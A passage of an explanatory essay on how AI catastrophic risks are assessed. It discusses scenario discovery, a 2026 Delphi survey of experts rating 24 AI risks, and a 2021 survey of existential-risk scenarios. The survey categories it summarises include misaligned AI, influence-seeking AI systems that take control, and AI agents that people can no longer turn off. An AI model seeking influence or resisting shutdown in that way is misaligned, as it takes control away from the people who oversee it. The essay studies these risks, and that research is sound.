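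| Causes named in the rule | Share of all runs selected | Share of selected runs that are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 42% | 56% |
| 4 | 32% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 100% |

The two-cause rule is the grid from that example, with the same 42% in its dangerous cells. An analyst can use scenario discovery to measure how much two axes leave out and to see that adding a third would help, but a five-cause catastrophe still won't fit on two axes.

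All of this requires a simulation, and no validated simulation exists of how society, including courts, labour markets and voters, responds to AI. Economic models of AI calculate wages and growth, but not whether a regulator can still do its job.

Running a model more times cannot reveal a mechanism that its equations leave out. If the equations fix the share of harm that institutions prevent at 90%, no number of runs will show institutional erosion. For now, scenario discovery could at best identify which assumptions produce a catastrophe in a particular model. That would still be useful, because researchers could then check those assumptions against evidence.

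### How 272 experts rated the risks

Researchers can compare AI risks without a simulation by asking experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

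The study covered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for eight of the risks. The top three could happen suddenly, and the others would mostly cause harm through their effects on society.

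| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | 5% to 10% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |

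Experts don't ignore systemic risks. Three of the five risks they rated most severe were systemic, and the averages for those five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The table's ranking is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%) and dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlap widely.

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm to something like democracy or privacy. That threshold is much lower than in most writing on existential risk, and Covid would have met it several times over. The ratings are therefore evidence about very bad outcomes from which humanity would probably recover.

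The surveyed experts' probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

The method may understate slow risks in particular. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture levels of harm from an attack than from a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed something that worried the experts, or that the risk stood out more to people outside the field. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and such a process is hard to measure in deaths by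 2030.

### Risks that experts rated one at a time

The Delphi study did not ask about combinations of risks. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess the joint probability of the risks, and that their categories required them to label risks separately even when those risks overlap or interact.

Without that information, the ratings are consistent with very different overall chances of catastrophe. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. If the others happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be about 22%.

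Separate ratings can also miss a catastrophe made of smaller losses. Suppose fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment caused by AI each cost $40 billion. The total of $120 billion would be catastrophic by the study's definition, but no single loss would be. The individual losses wouldn't fit any level on the scale, because the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and left a gap beneath it.

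The ratings probably already include some interactions between risks. An expert who estimates the danger from cyberattacks has to make assumptions about how well governments will respond. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it "is a direct cause of other harms". The same disaster could therefore count towards several risks. As with a grid that averages over its missing factors, readers can't tell from these numbers which combinations the experts had in mind.

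In free-text comments, several experts described combinations of risks. One found three risks most concerning "particularly when combined", and imagined a few companies gathering everyone's data and selling it to a government that used it for surveillance. Another expected mass job losses to reduce tax receipts, leaving governments with large deficits and civil unrest. A third thought people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them too much to turn them off. The researchers published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell how common such views were, but at least some respondents readily thought of pathways that the questionnaire had no place for.

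### The weight on "other"

An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), asked specifically about existential catastrophe. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide 100% among five explanations and "other scenarios".

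| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems learn to seek influence and eventually take control |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI pursues measurable targets instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence |
| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a devastating war between people |
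| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20% and the average was 25%. Some researchers described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time.

The result is good evidence that the familiar list was incomplete, but it only weakly indicates what was missing. "Other" could include the moderate pathways that Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Kulveit and colleagues described several years later, but it could also include neglected extremes. A category with no limits should also attract some weight simply because it covers so much. The list already had an entry for one slow pathway, the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals, which resembles part of gradual disempowerment.

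The respondents were also very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less.

This survey did not ask about combinations either. Its answers had to add up to 100%, so each catastrophe could belong to only one scenario. The definition of easy-to-measure goals excluded any case in which AI systems later took over, so a catastrophe that began with years of misplaced targets and ended in a takeover would count only as a takeover. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised this habit of classifying a disaster by the last step in its causal chain in 2019. One of the survey's authors later acknowledged problems with treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive.

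### A question about pairs

The two surveys show that experts take slow and systemic dangers seriously, and that in 2020 many suspected the usual list was too short. But they barely test the claim about combinations, because neither shows whether experts believe that several moderate problems would be much worse together than apart.

A survey could measure how risks interact by asking experts four questions about each pair. Suppose they put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% if AI adoption is limited and auditors are strong, 5% if adoption is wide and auditors are strong, 6% if adoption is limited and auditors are weak, and 20% if adoption is wide and auditors are weak. Wide adoption alone adds 3 percentage points and weak auditors alone add 4, which would bring the total to 9%. The remaining 11 points are the interaction.

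The 24 risks in the Delphi study form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, too many for a survey to cover. Saeri and colleagues already worried about overburdening their experts. Researchers could instead use 40 questions to ask about ten pairs, chosen from the combinations that experts described in their comments. The answers would be opinions from people whose forecasts may be too pessimistic, but they would give scenario writers a reason to develop one moderate combination before another.
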